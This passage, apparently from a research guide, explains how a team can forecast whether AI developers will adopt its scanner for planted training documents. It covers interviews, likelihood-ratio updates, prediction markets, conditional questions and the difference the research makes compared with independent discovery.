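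The 97 interviewees were academic and industry researchers talking about their own work. Most were not deciding whether a company should adopt anything, so the 15% isn't a base rate for the scanner. Their answers still give the team a reason to go back to its own interviewees after six months and ask what they have done, with questions such as "Has anyone run the code?"

### Pressure and inconvenience

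An interviewer also needs a list of possible obstacles, because staff may mention only the one they thought of most recently. A short forum comment is a good starting point. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on techniques for making AI systems safe, depends on larger companies to use what it develops. In a 2021 online Q&A, a reader asked its staff to imagine that by 2035 Redwood had built excellent safety tools but the richest companies weren't using them enough, and to explain what had gone wrong.

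In *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) gave a simple model in which companies will use reliable safety techniques if the pressure to do so is greater than the inconvenience. The pressure can come from leaders, employees, investors, regulators or customers. For the scanner, an interviewer could go through this list and ask who at A has raised the subject of planted documents in the past year. If nobody has, even a small inconvenience may stop adoption.

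Shlegeris lists four sources of inconvenience that can matter even when a technique is as good and as cheap as its rivals. The technique may need different technology; his example is a method that works only in Haskell, a programming language with few of the tools AI engineers rely on. It may make a process more complicated. It may require skills the company lacks or tasks its staff dislike, such as managing the people who label data. Finally, it may require an independent team that looks for faults and whose warnings the company takes seriously. The scanner would probably fit A's technology if A already filters its data, but the need for an independent team would probably be an obstacle if nobody at A has the authority to hold back a collection of flagged documents.

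Adoption can then fail because the company hardly cares about the problem, because it cares but finds the technique too inconvenient, or because the technique makes its models worse or more expensive than its competitors'. The scanner team might increase the pressure on A by publicly demonstrating an attack, and it could reduce the inconvenience by writing a version of the code that fits A's existing filters. Neither would help if the scanner removes so much harmless text that A's models get worse.

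Buck Shlegeris said he would be surprised if companies refused fairly easy measures because they didn't care, and he saw much of the purpose of applied safety research as making techniques more convenient. He also guessed that perhaps 30% of the risk of AI accidents comes from companies not using solutions that researchers had more or less worked out. These are one researcher's opinions from 2021, without supporting data. The model also can't produce a probability, because pressure and inconvenience have no common unit. It is useful as a checklist, and it fits the finding that American cities adopted changes to existing messages far more often than new messages.

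### How to run the interviews

The team should choose roles before looking for people, because it will be tempted to start with people it knows, who are mostly researchers and mostly friendly. Interviewing one person in each of the four roles at A, B and C would take 12 interviews, and adding a former employee of each company would bring the total to 15. The team should keep a list of everyone it approaches, including those who never reply, and should interview at least one person who has turned down a similar method.

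The lead author shouldn't conduct the interviews, because people will find it harder to criticise the scanner to her. An interviewer with no stake in the result can also describe the scanner alongside two or three rival methods without revealing whose it is. Each interview could take 45 minutes and follow this order.

| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Past methods | "Which outside methods for checking training data has your team considered in the past two years? What happened to each?" |
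| The last decision | "Who approved the last one that you put into use, and how long did it take?" |
| Fit | (After a short description of the scanner) "Where in your process would this go?" |
| Pressure | "Who at the company would want this? Who outside it has asked for something similar?" |
| Obstacles | "Imagine that it is March 2029 and your company never used it. What is the most likely reason?" |
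| Owner | "Who would run it, and what would that person have to stop doing?" |
| Early signs | "If your company were going to use it, what would have happened six months from now?" |
| Probability | "What is the chance that your company will use it on the training data of a model released by 1 March 2029?" |
| Source | "Which of your answers come from your own work, and which did you hear from colleagues?" |

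The interview starts with past methods because staff can report what they have seen, and others at the same company can confirm it. An engineer who has just remembered that her team considered six methods and kept one is also less likely to give the scanner a 70% chance of adoption. This could anchor her answer too strongly to the past, so interviewers concerned about that can ask for the probability at both the start and the end.

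The question about an owner tests whether an intention has turned into a plan. *From Intention to Enactment* (2026) surveyed 1,670 students and found that 35% of those who intended to exercise regularly weren't doing so. Those who acted on their intentions reported more planning and stronger habits than those who didn't. The survey measured everything at once, so exercising may have led to the planning. But if a manager at A can name the engineer, the month and the task that would have to wait, she has at least thought about what adoption would require.

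The wording of the probability question matters a good deal. Juster describes an earlier survey that asked people about their plans on a scale from 0 to 10, with three points labeled "certain", "fifty-fifty" and "no plans at all". Answers clustered at those three points, and the scale was hardly more informative than a simple question about intentions. A pilot in Detroit asked about chances instead, but only the middle of the scale had a number (50-50), and too many people chose it. When the 1964 survey labeled every point with both words and a number, such as "slight possibility (2 in 10)", and gave people some practice questions first, answers no longer clustered in the middle.

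The interviewer should ask about the event instead of the company's plans, offer a scale with a number at every point, and practise with an easy question, such as the chance that A releases a new model this year. The 1964 scale has no point between 1% and 10%, which is too coarse for the scanner, so the team should add 2% and 5%.

Juster also noticed that a household with an 80% chance of buying one of four appliances might answer 80% for each of the four. Similarly, an engineer who is fairly sure that A will add some check for planted documents might answer 80% for the scanner and for each rival method. The interviewer should first ask for the chance that A uses any such check, and then divide that chance among the methods.

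Interviewers should ask everyone every question. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024 about the future of AI and what the field should do. He warns that if seven of them expressed a view, the other ten didn't necessarily disagree, because not every subject came up in every interview. He also found that people interpreted the same question differently. His interviews weren't about adoption, but the scanner team would have both problems if it counted how many people mentioned slow processing as an obstacle. It can avoid them by asking everyone about processing time and giving them the same definition of "use on a released model".

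The team should promise only the confidentiality it can provide. It can promise not to publish names, employers or quotations, to store notes separately from identities, and to delete anything an interviewee withdraws, but it can't promise that nobody will guess who took part. There may be only three people who manage training data at A, B or C, so calling one of them "a data manager at a leading developer" would do little to hide her identity. It is safer to publish only a combined estimate for all three companies. The interviewer should also say at the start that the team doesn't want trade secrets, and should find out whether the interviewee needs her employer's permission. Permission makes the interview safer for her but may make her answers more guarded. If the team might later ask her to give confidential evidence to the panel that settles the question, it should tell her before she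 agrees to the interview.

### Turning answers into a probability

The team's working estimate is an 18% chance that at least one of the three developers uses the scanner. After each interview answer, the team multiplies the odds by that answer's likelihood ratio. Each row of the table starts again from 18%, and all the percentages are illustrative.

| What the team hears | Chance of hearing it if adoption will happen | Chance of hearing it if not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
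|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher at A says the scanner "sounds interesting" | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 21% |
| An engineer at A asks for the code | 40% | 20% | 2 | 31% |
| An engineer says A has finished a trial, and names the person who would run the scanner | 30% | 10% | 3 | 40% |
| A's data manager says A will add no new filters before March 2029 | 30% | 50% | 0.6 | 12% |

The finished trial triples the odds from 0.22 (0.18 / 0.82) to 0.66, which is a probability of 40%. "Sounds interesting" raises the estimate by only three points because most people would say it even if their company wasn't going to use the scanner. The refusal from A's data manager lowers the estimate by only six points because B or C could still adopt the scanner.

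The expert panel had said that a trial within 12 months would raise the chance of use to 50%. The estimate here is 40% because the panel assumed that the trial had definitely happened, whereas the team has only one engineer's account. She might use the word "trial" for an afternoon's test on a few documents. If A confirmed a proper trial, the team could use the panel's 50%.

If a favourable answer raises the estimate, the lack of one must lower it. If a researcher at A doesn't call the scanner interesting, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.25, or 0.4, which lowers the estimate from 18% to 8%. The team would expect a favourable answer about 78% of the time, so its average estimate after the interview is 0.78 × 21% + 0.22 × 8%, which is still 18%. A team that expects interviews to raise its estimate on average is either giving too much weight to praise or assuming that the interviews themselves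 will make adoption more likely.

The team also has to avoid counting evidence twice. The panel included a former data manager from a developer and had already heard about A's plans for its filters. If an engineer at A tells the interviewer about the same plans, she is confirming information the 18% already reflects. Similarly, the base rate came from what happened to 12 earlier methods, so hearing again that A rejected several of them shouldn't lower the estimate.

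Nobody is known to have measured these ratios at AI developers. Figures from car buyers and health studies suggest a ratio of about 2 to 5 for a stated intention, but the people in those studies were describing what they themselves would do. For a researcher with no power over A's data processing, a ratio close to 1 is more reasonable. The team should write down its ratios before the interviews, because afterwards it will be tempted to assign the largest ratio to the most encouraging answer.

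### When two colleagues agree

Suppose a second engineer at A also says that the company has finished a trial. The two engineers are probably describing the same trial, and may have learned about it in the same meeting. The team therefore has to estimate the ratio for the second answer given that it has already heard the first, instead of multiplying by 3 again, which would raise the estimate from 40% to 66%. If the second engineer would confirm the story 65% of the time when adoption is coming and 50% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 1.3 and the estimate rises to 46%. If she is only repeating what her colleague told her, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 40%.

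Small ratios can distort the estimate even more when a team multiplies them. If ten researchers at A each say that the scanner "sounds interesting" and the team treats their answers as independent, it multiplies ten ratios of 1.2 to get 6.2, which raises the estimate from 18% to 58%. But the researchers share an employer, priorities and probably a habit of encouraging other researchers, so the tenth polite answer adds almost no evidence to the first.

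The last question in the interview helps here because it separates what people have seen for themselves from what they have heard. Twelve interviews across four roles and three companies will also give the team more independent evidence than 12 with researchers at one company. An engineer and a product owner at company A know different things about the decision, and a product owner at company B is unlikely to have been in the same meetings as either. The interviews still won't be fully independent if staff at all three companies have read the same enthusiastic blog post about the scanner.

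### How interviews can change the outcome

An interview can also make adoption more likely. A's data manager may not have heard of the scanner before the interview, but by the end she knows what it does, where it would fit in her process and which of her engineers could run it. If she then mentions it at a team meeting, the interview will have caused the first stages of adoption.

The 97 interviews with AI researchers may have influenced the participants. Some reported new beliefs or actions, but there was no comparison group, so some of them might have changed without the conversation. Still, the interviewer had presented arguments for taking the risks seriously, much as the scanner's lead author would if she conducted the interviews herself.

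Interviewing staff probably increases their enthusiasm for an output more than their use of it. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) collected 47 experiments that strengthened some people's intentions and then compared their behaviour with that of a control group. According to a summary in *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a medium-to-large change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. A series of friendly interviews could therefore make the team's contacts much more enthusiastic but adoption only slightly more likely.

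A team that mainly wants developers to use its scanner will welcome this effect, but it makes the forecast harder to interpret, because 18% was the chance of adoption without the interviews. If the team thinks that talking to 12 people will raise the chance by two points whatever the interviewees say, it should start updating from 20%. A ratio of 1.2 would then give 23% instead of 21%. A funder should also know whether a figure includes this effect, since a project that has had 12 interviews with potential users isn't directly comparable with one that has had none.

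The interviewer can reduce an interview's effect on adoption by describing several methods neutrally and leaving any persuasion for a separate meeting. To measure the effect, a research group with 20 similar methods could choose ten at random, interview developers' staff about those, and compare how many of each ten the developers adopt. So few methods would be adopted that the comparison could detect only a very large effect. The scanner team can't make this comparison because it has just one method, but it can record its 18% estimate before the first interview and a new estimate after the last, then score both when the panel announces the result.

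## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

The panel and the interviews depend on people the team has picked. A public forecasting website would let anyone answer and would show a running estimate for the whole two years. Some sites average people's forecasts and others let people trade on the outcome, and the two methods can give quite different probabilities.

### Averages and prices

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, people enter probabilities, and the site combines them, usually by taking a median. It later scores each forecaster against the outcome. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When a contract costs 20 cents, people can expect to gain by buying if they put the chance above 20%, or by selling if they put it lower. Trading moves the price until the two sides balance, so people usually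 read 20 cents as a probability of 20%.

That reading can be badly wrong for unlikely events. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) describes work by the economist Charles Manski showing that limited budgets can push such a price above what the median trader believes. Suppose 100 traders have $100 each. Ten of them think the scanner has a 15% chance of use, and the other 90 think it has a 2% chance. At a price of 10 cents, the ten optimists can buy 10,000 contracts with their $1,000. The other 90 can spend their $9,000 betting against the same number of contracts at 90 cents each. The price therefore settles at 10 cents, which implies a 10% chance, although the traders' average belief is 3.3%.

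Long deadlines cause a similar error. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a guaranteed dollar in two years is worth about 92 cents today. Even traders who are sure nobody will use the scanner have little reason to push the price below 8 cents unless the market pays interest.

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms can give very different probabilities for the same event. In May 2025, the price on Manifold implied a 12% chance of a general pause in large training runs before 2026. The Metaculus forecast was 2.5% a month later and had fallen to 0.1% by October. Both sites used the same settlement rules, so wording can't explain the gap. A funder who multiplied the benefit of a pause by 12% would get a result nearly five times as large as one who used 2.5%.

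A platform's median avoids the problems with budgets and interest, but it may include forecasts that people made months ago and never revised. The median is still the better choice for the scanner, because adoption has a low probability, the deadline is distant and a market would probably attract few traders. A market price is easier to trust when many people trade for meaningful stakes and the event is soon.

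### Who knows what a developer plans

The argument for asking a crowd is that each person knows something different. One has read a draft bill, another has talked to a senator's staff, and a third knows how often such bills fail. Combining their forecasts pools this knowledge and partly cancels out their individual mistakes. The argument holds only if somebody in the crowd has the relevant facts, people's mistakes are largely independent, and those who know more have a reason to take part.

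These assumptions are reasonable for many laws, but weak for developer A's data processing. Perhaps a dozen people know whether A plans to add a scanner, and the public forecasters have all read the same system cards and blog posts. The mistakes they share don't cancel out:

typical error of the average = √(shared error² + individual error² / number of people)

Suppose the error that forecasters share is typically 10 percentage points and each person's own error is typically 15. A single forecaster will then typically be wrong by 18 points, the average of 20 forecasters by 10.5, and the average of 200 by 10.1. Adding forecasters beyond the first 20 therefore improves accuracy very little unless the new ones know something different.

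Markets have an additional problem when only a few people are well informed. If traders suspect that an employee of A is in the market, they won't want to bet against her, so she may find nobody to trade with. An automated market maker solves this by always offering a price, which it moves after each trade. In the most common design, which the economist Robin Hanson devised, a trader who moves the price gets

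profit if yes = *b* × ln(new price / old price)

profit if no = *b* × ln((1 − new price) / (1 − old price))

where *b* is a sum of money that the organiser chooses. With *b* at $100, an informed trader who moves the price from 20% to 60% gains $110 if a developer uses the scanner and loses $69 if none does. If 60% is right, she can expect to make $38. The organiser could lose up to $161 and can think of this as the price of the information.

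The people with the best information usually aren't allowed to trade on it. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, which its policy forbids, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The article also reports an analytics firm's claim that it found 77 suspicious positions tied to events at OpenAI. In May 2026, US authorities charged a Google engineer with using unpublished search rankings to make about $1.2 million. The case relies on commodities fraud and wire fraud laws, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* (2026), which advises both private and listed companies to review their rules.

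Staff must keep A's plans confidential even on a platform that involves no money. An engineer who enters 95% because she has seen A's plans reveals them, and a sudden jump in the forecast could warn attackers that A has begun scanning. When money is at stake, people who influence the decision could also profit from it. For example, a product owner could bet against the scanner and then refuse to install it. In Chakraborty and Das's model of this problem, prices reflect the participants' information when some of the people who decide the outcome are unlikely to trade. The scanner team should therefore collect inside information through authorised interviews and confidential statements, and should not offer staff money to trade.

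### Markets inside companies

A company can let its staff trade on internal information without making the price public. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied such markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials producer that the published version does not name. The markets had 1,465 traders at Google, 902 at Ford and 57 at the third company. The only rewards were small prizes or public recognition.

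Prices in Google's prediction markets were roughly calibrated overall but too optimistic about the company. The bias came from questions about whether teams would finish projects on schedule, where the price of success was about 24 percentage points too high after allowing for other biases. Prices showed no clear optimism about product quality and demand, and were too pessimistic about outside news. New employees, project members and project members' friends were more optimistic than other traders. When Google's share price rose by 2%, prices for good outcomes rose by 3 or 4 points. The optimism had largely disappeared by the end of the period, as experienced traders bet against it and unsuccessful ones left.

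Adopting the scanner would resemble one of those projects, since it depends on A's own engineers finishing the work. If A opened an internal market on it, the first prices would probably be too high. The market would also have fewer independent opinions than traders. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found strong correlations between the trades of Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other.

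At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly sales had 25% less squared error than those of the company's expert, though chance could explain the difference. Ford's markets on whether focus groups would like proposed car features did much worse. Prices below 70 cents were much too high, and features with mixed support among employees apparently never reached the required level in focus groups. These markets ran for only about two weeks, so traders had little time to learn. At the third company, hand-picked employees traded mostly on outside events such as economic figures, and the prices showed almost no bias.

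Managers don't always want accurate forecasts of their own projects. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or limited a market after it predicted problems. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz describes building a second market at Google, in which about 15,000 employees had bet by late 2022. He found the same good calibration and optimism, but struggled to interest managers. He now thinks he should have asked more about competitors' progress, because forecasts about Google's own work ran into internal politics.

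Anthropic announced an internal prediction market in 2024, according to Schwarz. An outside research team can't count on seeing such a market's prices, but it could ask the company to include a question and share one figure in confidence. The team should also find out how many people traded and whether they included those who would have to run the scanner.

### The record on developers' practices

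In September 2023, the Metaculus users jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) opened several questions about safety practices at three developers. The questions included *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee*, *Will the listed AI companies/labs have merge and assist clauses* and *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*. A board risk committee is a group of directors who oversee a company's risks. A merge-and-assist clause is a promise to stop competing with another project that is close to building very advanced AI safely and help it instead.

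| Event | Forecasters | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a board risk committee before 2025 | 21 | Yes | No | No |
| Has a merge-and-assist clause on 1 January 2025 | 17 | Yes | No | No |
| Pauses a model before 2025 because of dangerous capabilities | 52 | No | No | No |

Metaculus now displays these results in place of the forecasts, and the results alone don't show how accurate the forecasts were. OpenAI had published its merge-and-assist clause in 2018, so a forecaster who said yes was predicting that the company would keep an existing promise, which is usually easier than predicting a new one. The clause didn't require OpenAI to do anything yet. In late 2025, 27 forecasters gave a 1% chance that OpenAI would use the clause to support another developer by the start of 2026, and that question resolved as no.

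Even with the final forecasts, nine outcomes would be too few to compare forecasters. Suppose one person had given all nine events a 10% chance and another had given them all 30%. Their mean Brier scores would be 0.188 and 0.179, so the second would have done slightly better. If OpenAI had not created a board risk committee, the scores would be 0.099 and 0.134, and the first would have done clearly better. Two yes results out of nine are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 60%. That range assumes the cases are independent, but they involve only three companies, and both yes results are for OpenAI.

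A few forecasts on related questions can be scored. Metaculus' *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team* showed a 50% chance for 2026 in January 2025 and 64% that September. The question resolved as yes, so the two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.13. In RyanBeck's *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies* (2023), 15 people forecast how many developers would say they intended to follow a G7 code of conduct. Between one and three did so before 2025, though the question did not measure whether they followed the code.

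Forecasts of safety practices can also fall just because the deadline is approaching. On Metaculus' *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior* (2024), the probability for Google DeepMind had fallen from 50% to 20% by October 2025, less than three months before the deadline. A funder who quotes a platform's figure should therefore give both its date and the question's deadline.

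### A forecast about American policy

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, held a two-day workshop on AI policy. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts took part, and an average of five or six answered each question (Aldred, 2023, *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*). Their median forecast gave the United States a 7% chance of adopting, by 2027, a restriction on AI models' APIs, the interfaces through which other programs send them requests. The restriction would block requests that could let a system built on a language model improve itself.

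No American rule of this kind was known at the end of November 2026. If none appears before the deadline, the 7% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.005, but one result is only weak evidence that the workshop's forecasters were well calibrated.

Other questions about API restrictions have drawn much higher probabilities because they concern who may use a model. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* showed a 35% chance that the United States would deny some organisations access to generative AI through an API before 2026. Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access to some APIs to generative AI* (2024) showed a 90% chance of some restriction before 2030, but only seven people had made forecasts. The government's June 2026 order suspending foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models might satisfy such a question, but it would not satisfy the workshop's question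 because it was not about models improving themselves.

The workshop also gave a 15% chance that the United States would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023, about five months after Aldred's report, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Aldred's summary could mean either that a requirement would be introduced before 2026 or that one would be in force at the start of 2026. The forecast scores 0.72 on the first reading and 0.02 on the second, unless another such requirement was in force by then.

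### If the method is published with code

A conditional question counts only if its condition is met. The scanner team could ask, "If we publish the method with code, will A, B or C use it?" and ask the same question about publishing without code. Once the team had decided, it would annul the question whose condition failed. The difference between the two answers may mostly reflect the team's reasons for publishing the code rather than the effect of publishing it.

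Suppose there is an even chance that a developer has privately shown interest. With interest, the chance of use is 35% if the team publishes code and 32% if it doesn't. Without interest, the chances are 5% and 4%. Preparing the code takes work, so the team publishes it 80% of the time when a developer is interested and 20% of the time when none is. Forecasters who know all this except whether a developer is interested should answer:

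with code: 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 5% = 29%

without code: 0.2 × 32% + 0.8 × 4% = 10%

The gap is 19 percentage points, but publishing the code raises the chance of use by only 2 points on average. The other 17 points arise because publication is a sign of interest. A team that assumed publication caused the whole gap might spend months preparing code for developers who don't want it.

Even accurate conditional forecasts don't show how much a policy would change an outcome, as Dynomight (2022) explains in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. One play-money market gave an 18% chance that somebody would launch a nuclear weapon in combat if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Combined with two related markets, it implied a 5.4% chance if NATO did not. The declaration might have led to a war, but it might also have revealed that NATO's leaders were willing to take other risks. Similarly,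 Aldred reports a 90% chance of self-improving AI systems without API restrictions and 67% with them, and suggests that promoting such a policy could therefore have a high impact. But a country that adopts the policy may also be more cautious in other ways, so the policy itself may account for less than the 23-point difference.

Hanson thinks this problem is manageable. In *Decision Selection Bias* he argues that the gap misleads only when the decision depends on information that the prices don't reflect. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* recommends letting people with that information trade and announcing when the decision will happen. In the example, if the team told forecasters whether a developer was interested, the gap would shrink to the true effect of 3 points or 1 point. But the developer might not allow the team to disclose this.

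Another remedy is to sometimes make the decision at random. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, a coin toss decides and the bets count. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back and the organiser decides freely. This breaks the link between publication and interest, but traders have less reason to research the question because they know their bets will probably be cancelled. On a platform with few forecasters, the team loses less by disclosing as much as it can.

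Using forecasts to make the decision can introduce a different error. Suppose a funder will support whichever of two methods has the higher market price and cancel the bets on the other. Method X has a 60% chance of adoption. Method Y is either certain to be adopted or certain not to be, with a 59% chance that it will be, and other traders may find out which before the funder decides. A trader should pay more for Y, even though X is more likely to be adopted. If Y is bound to fail, its price will probably drop, the funder will choose X, and the trader will get a refund. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* shows this with a similar example about coins. One commenter objects that the argument is weaker when a trader's own bid could cause the funder to choose Y, because the bet might then count even if Y is bad.

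Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because a forecast is scored only if its condition is met. Metaculus asked when artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, would arrive under two opposite conditions. The forecast was May 2030 if at least three leading developers jointly promised before 2026 to constrain their AI's capabilities, and April 2028 if they didn't. They made no such promise, so Metaculus annulled the first question, leaving the May 2030 forecast unscored.

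### When a forecast changes the decision

A visible forecast can prompt people to act in ways that change the outcome. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees betting on its internal prediction market gave the next attempt little chance. A manager told a company meeting that the pessimistic betting had led the company to look into the problem and change its plans. Google made the hire that quarter. Someone who had forecast 10% would have received a Brier score of 0.81, even though 10% may have been the right probability if nobody had seen the forecast.

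A low forecast for the scanner could reduce its chance of use if A's engineers see the forecast and decide that the tool has no future. Suppose the chance of use is 10% plus half of the team's published forecast. A forecast of 20% would then be correct, because 10% plus half of 20% is 20%. A forecast of 40% would raise the chance to 30%, which would help the scanner, but the forecast would still be too high.

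Sometimes no published forecast can be correct. Suppose a developer's managers respond to any forecast below 30% by raising the chance of adoption to 60%, but otherwise do nothing and leave it at 20%. Then every forecast below 30% is too low, and every forecast of 30% or more is too high. The team can avoid this by giving an independent person a sealed forecast before publishing anything. The forecast should state whether it assumes that developers will see the figure, and the team should score it only if that assumption holds.

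The effect of visible forecasts on decisions is difficult to measure. Cowgill and Zitzewitz wanted to choose at random which of Google's objectives would have a market, then compare how many the company achieved with and without one. They calculated that there were too few objectives to detect any plausible effect.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could help most with questions that attract few human forecasters. The Center for AI Safety's *Prophet Arena* argues that they could cover many more questions than human experts can. FutureSearch's forecasts for grant proposals were cheap to produce, but nobody can check their accuracy yet. Schwarz describes an earlier test in which Google's PaLM 2 model was more accurate than chance on the company's internal questions but less accurate than its employees. PaLM 2 dates from 2023, so that comparison is a poor guide to current systems.

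Even a much better model can't determine a developer's private plans from public documents. Asking the same model 50 times doesn't help either, because its answers share most of their errors. Using different systems can at least reveal uncertainty, as FutureSearch's comparison of two systems did.

An AI system could provide a starting price for a market with few traders. Ford's automated market maker opened every car feature at 50%, and early prices stayed much too close to that. An opening price of 15% or 20% for the scanner would need less correction. The AI could also read each new system card and revise its estimate when a developer mentions planted documents, while human forecasters might not revisit the question for months.

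The scanner team can test such a system on an unusually good set of past cases. Questions about past public events can be too easy because a model's training data may contain the outcomes. The team learned in confidence what happened to the 12 earlier methods, so those outcomes are much less likely to be in that data. The team could give the model only each method's original paper and ask it to estimate the chance of a trial and the chance of use on a released model. The team should keep the developers' answers out of the prompts, especially if A, B or C runs the model.

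## When the adopter may have had the idea independently

Suppose the panel announces in September 2029 that developer A has used the scanning method on a released model. The team can now score every forecast, but it still can't tell a funder what its research achieved, because its question covers any tool that works the same way, wherever the idea came from. A's engineers may have built their tool from the paper, built it without ever hearing of the paper, or read the paper a month before they would have had the idea themselves.

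### Three events behind one "yes"

A "yes" to whether a developer adopted a method can cover three claims: the developer uses the method, it does so because of this research, and it would have used such a method anyway. All three can be true, since an engineer can copy an idea that a colleague would soon have had.

A funder should care most about the difference made, which is the probability of use with the research minus the probability of use without it. This can be much smaller than the chance that the research is used. Suppose the scanner's prospects are better than the expert panel's 18%, with a 40% chance that at least one of the three developers uses the team's method and a 50% chance that at least one uses some check for planted documents, whatever its design. Suppose also that if the team had never published, the chance of some check would have been 35%. The difference made is then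 50% − 35%, or 15 percentage points, compared with the 40% chance that the team's method is used.

The table shows one way in which these figures could fit together.

| What happens after publication | Chance | Team's method in use? | Drawn from the research? | Some check in use without publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer builds the scanner from the paper and would otherwise have had no check | 15% | Yes | Yes | No |
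| A developer builds the scanner from the paper but would otherwise have made its own check | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A developer invents the same method independently | 15% | Yes | No | Yes |
| A developer uses only a different kind of check | 10% | No | No | Yes |
| No developer uses any check | 50% | No | No | No |

The team's method has a 40% chance of use, but only a 25% chance of use because of the research. The chance that the research gives users a check they would otherwise have lacked is 15%. (The table assumes that publication never puts a developer off. It might, if attackers read the paper and learned to evade every check of this kind.)

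If the scanner prevents 15 failures a year, multiplying by the 40% chance of use gives an expected benefit of 6 failures prevented a year. Multiplying the 15 by the difference made instead gives 2.25. The benefit is slightly larger if the scanner is better than the check a developer would have made itself. If that check would have prevented only 10 failures a year, the 10% chance that the scanner replaces it adds 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 failures prevented, for a total of 2.75.

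Sometimes the research only makes adoption happen sooner. If A would have built an equally good scanner eight months later without the paper, the paper prevents about 10 failures in total, no matter how long A uses the scanner.

### A good score for ideas that were coming anyway

The Brier score compares a forecast with what happened, but nobody observes what would have happened without the research. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record of predicting whether research is used and still know nothing about how much difference it made.

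Suppose one forecaster assesses ten ideas that developers are already working on. Each has a 90% chance of use if an outside team publishes it and 88% if none does. The forecaster correctly says 90% each time and can expect a mean Brier score of 0.09. A second forecaster assesses ten neglected ideas, each with a 20% chance of use if an outside team publishes it and 2% if none does. She correctly says 20% each time and can expect a score of 0.16. The first forecaster has the better (lower) score, but publishing all ten of his ideas would lead to only 0.2 extra adoptions on average, compared with 1.8 for hers.

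A funder that rewards researchers for uptake encourages them to choose ideas that adopters would have acted on anyway. A researcher who hears at a conference that three developers plan to add a filter can propose that filter and forecast its adoption confidently and correctly.

### How often several people have the same idea

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked the list as imprecise about what counted as the same idea. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 cases and argued in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought discoveries made by only one person were the exceptions that needed explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish,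 many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again.

Lists like these show that independent discovery happens, but not how often, because they leave out ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count both those ideas and the ones that several people had. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. Only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. From this, Clancy estimates that the chance of it happening to any given project is about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every result in one database, 2.9% of proteins had more than one team working on them independently. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first involved only about 0.02%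 of successful applications.

These rates are averages over all ideas, most of which few people care about. Proteins that looked likely to attract many citations also attracted far more teams, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found a similar pattern in four collections of multiple discoveries, including Merton's. The distributions had long tails, with a few discoveries having many more discoverers than Merton's Poisson model predicts. Li, Lin and Wu conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. Their citation data don't fully support this, because they treat papers as multiples if they displaced the same earlier work, and two such papers may have influenced each other.

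Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, found a way to collect recent cases automatically. If later authors repeatedly cite two papers side by side in the same brackets, the two probably report the same discovery. In his doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge* (2013), he identified 578 simultaneous discoveries this way. The public dataset he released with *Idea twins* (2020) has 10,927 pairs of papers, according to Clancy. That is a small share of the 29.3 million papers in the database he searched, but the method can detect a pair only if enough later papers with available full text cite both.

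Papers that report the same discovery may not be independent. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classed 64 of the 80 papers it examined as simultaneous discoveries. In 34 of them, the authors acknowledged an independent counterpart. The other 30 were by authors who had split one discovery across several of their own papers.

The estimate for the scanner covers 24 months, so a 2% to 3% yearly chance that somebody else publishes the idea becomes 4% to 6%. Clancy suggests that the yearly chance might be 10% for an idea that people can already see is important, which gives 19% over two years. The team's 35% corresponds to about 19% a year, almost twice Clancy's figure for an important idea. It may still be reasonable, because it covers any check for planted documents, and developers have their own reasons to want one. But a developer would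 have to use the idea as well as think of it.

The team could check its 35% estimate against its 12 earlier methods for protecting training data. For each method, it could ask the developers whether they already had something similar, or were building it, when the paper came out. If they say yes for only one of the 12, the team should lower its estimate.

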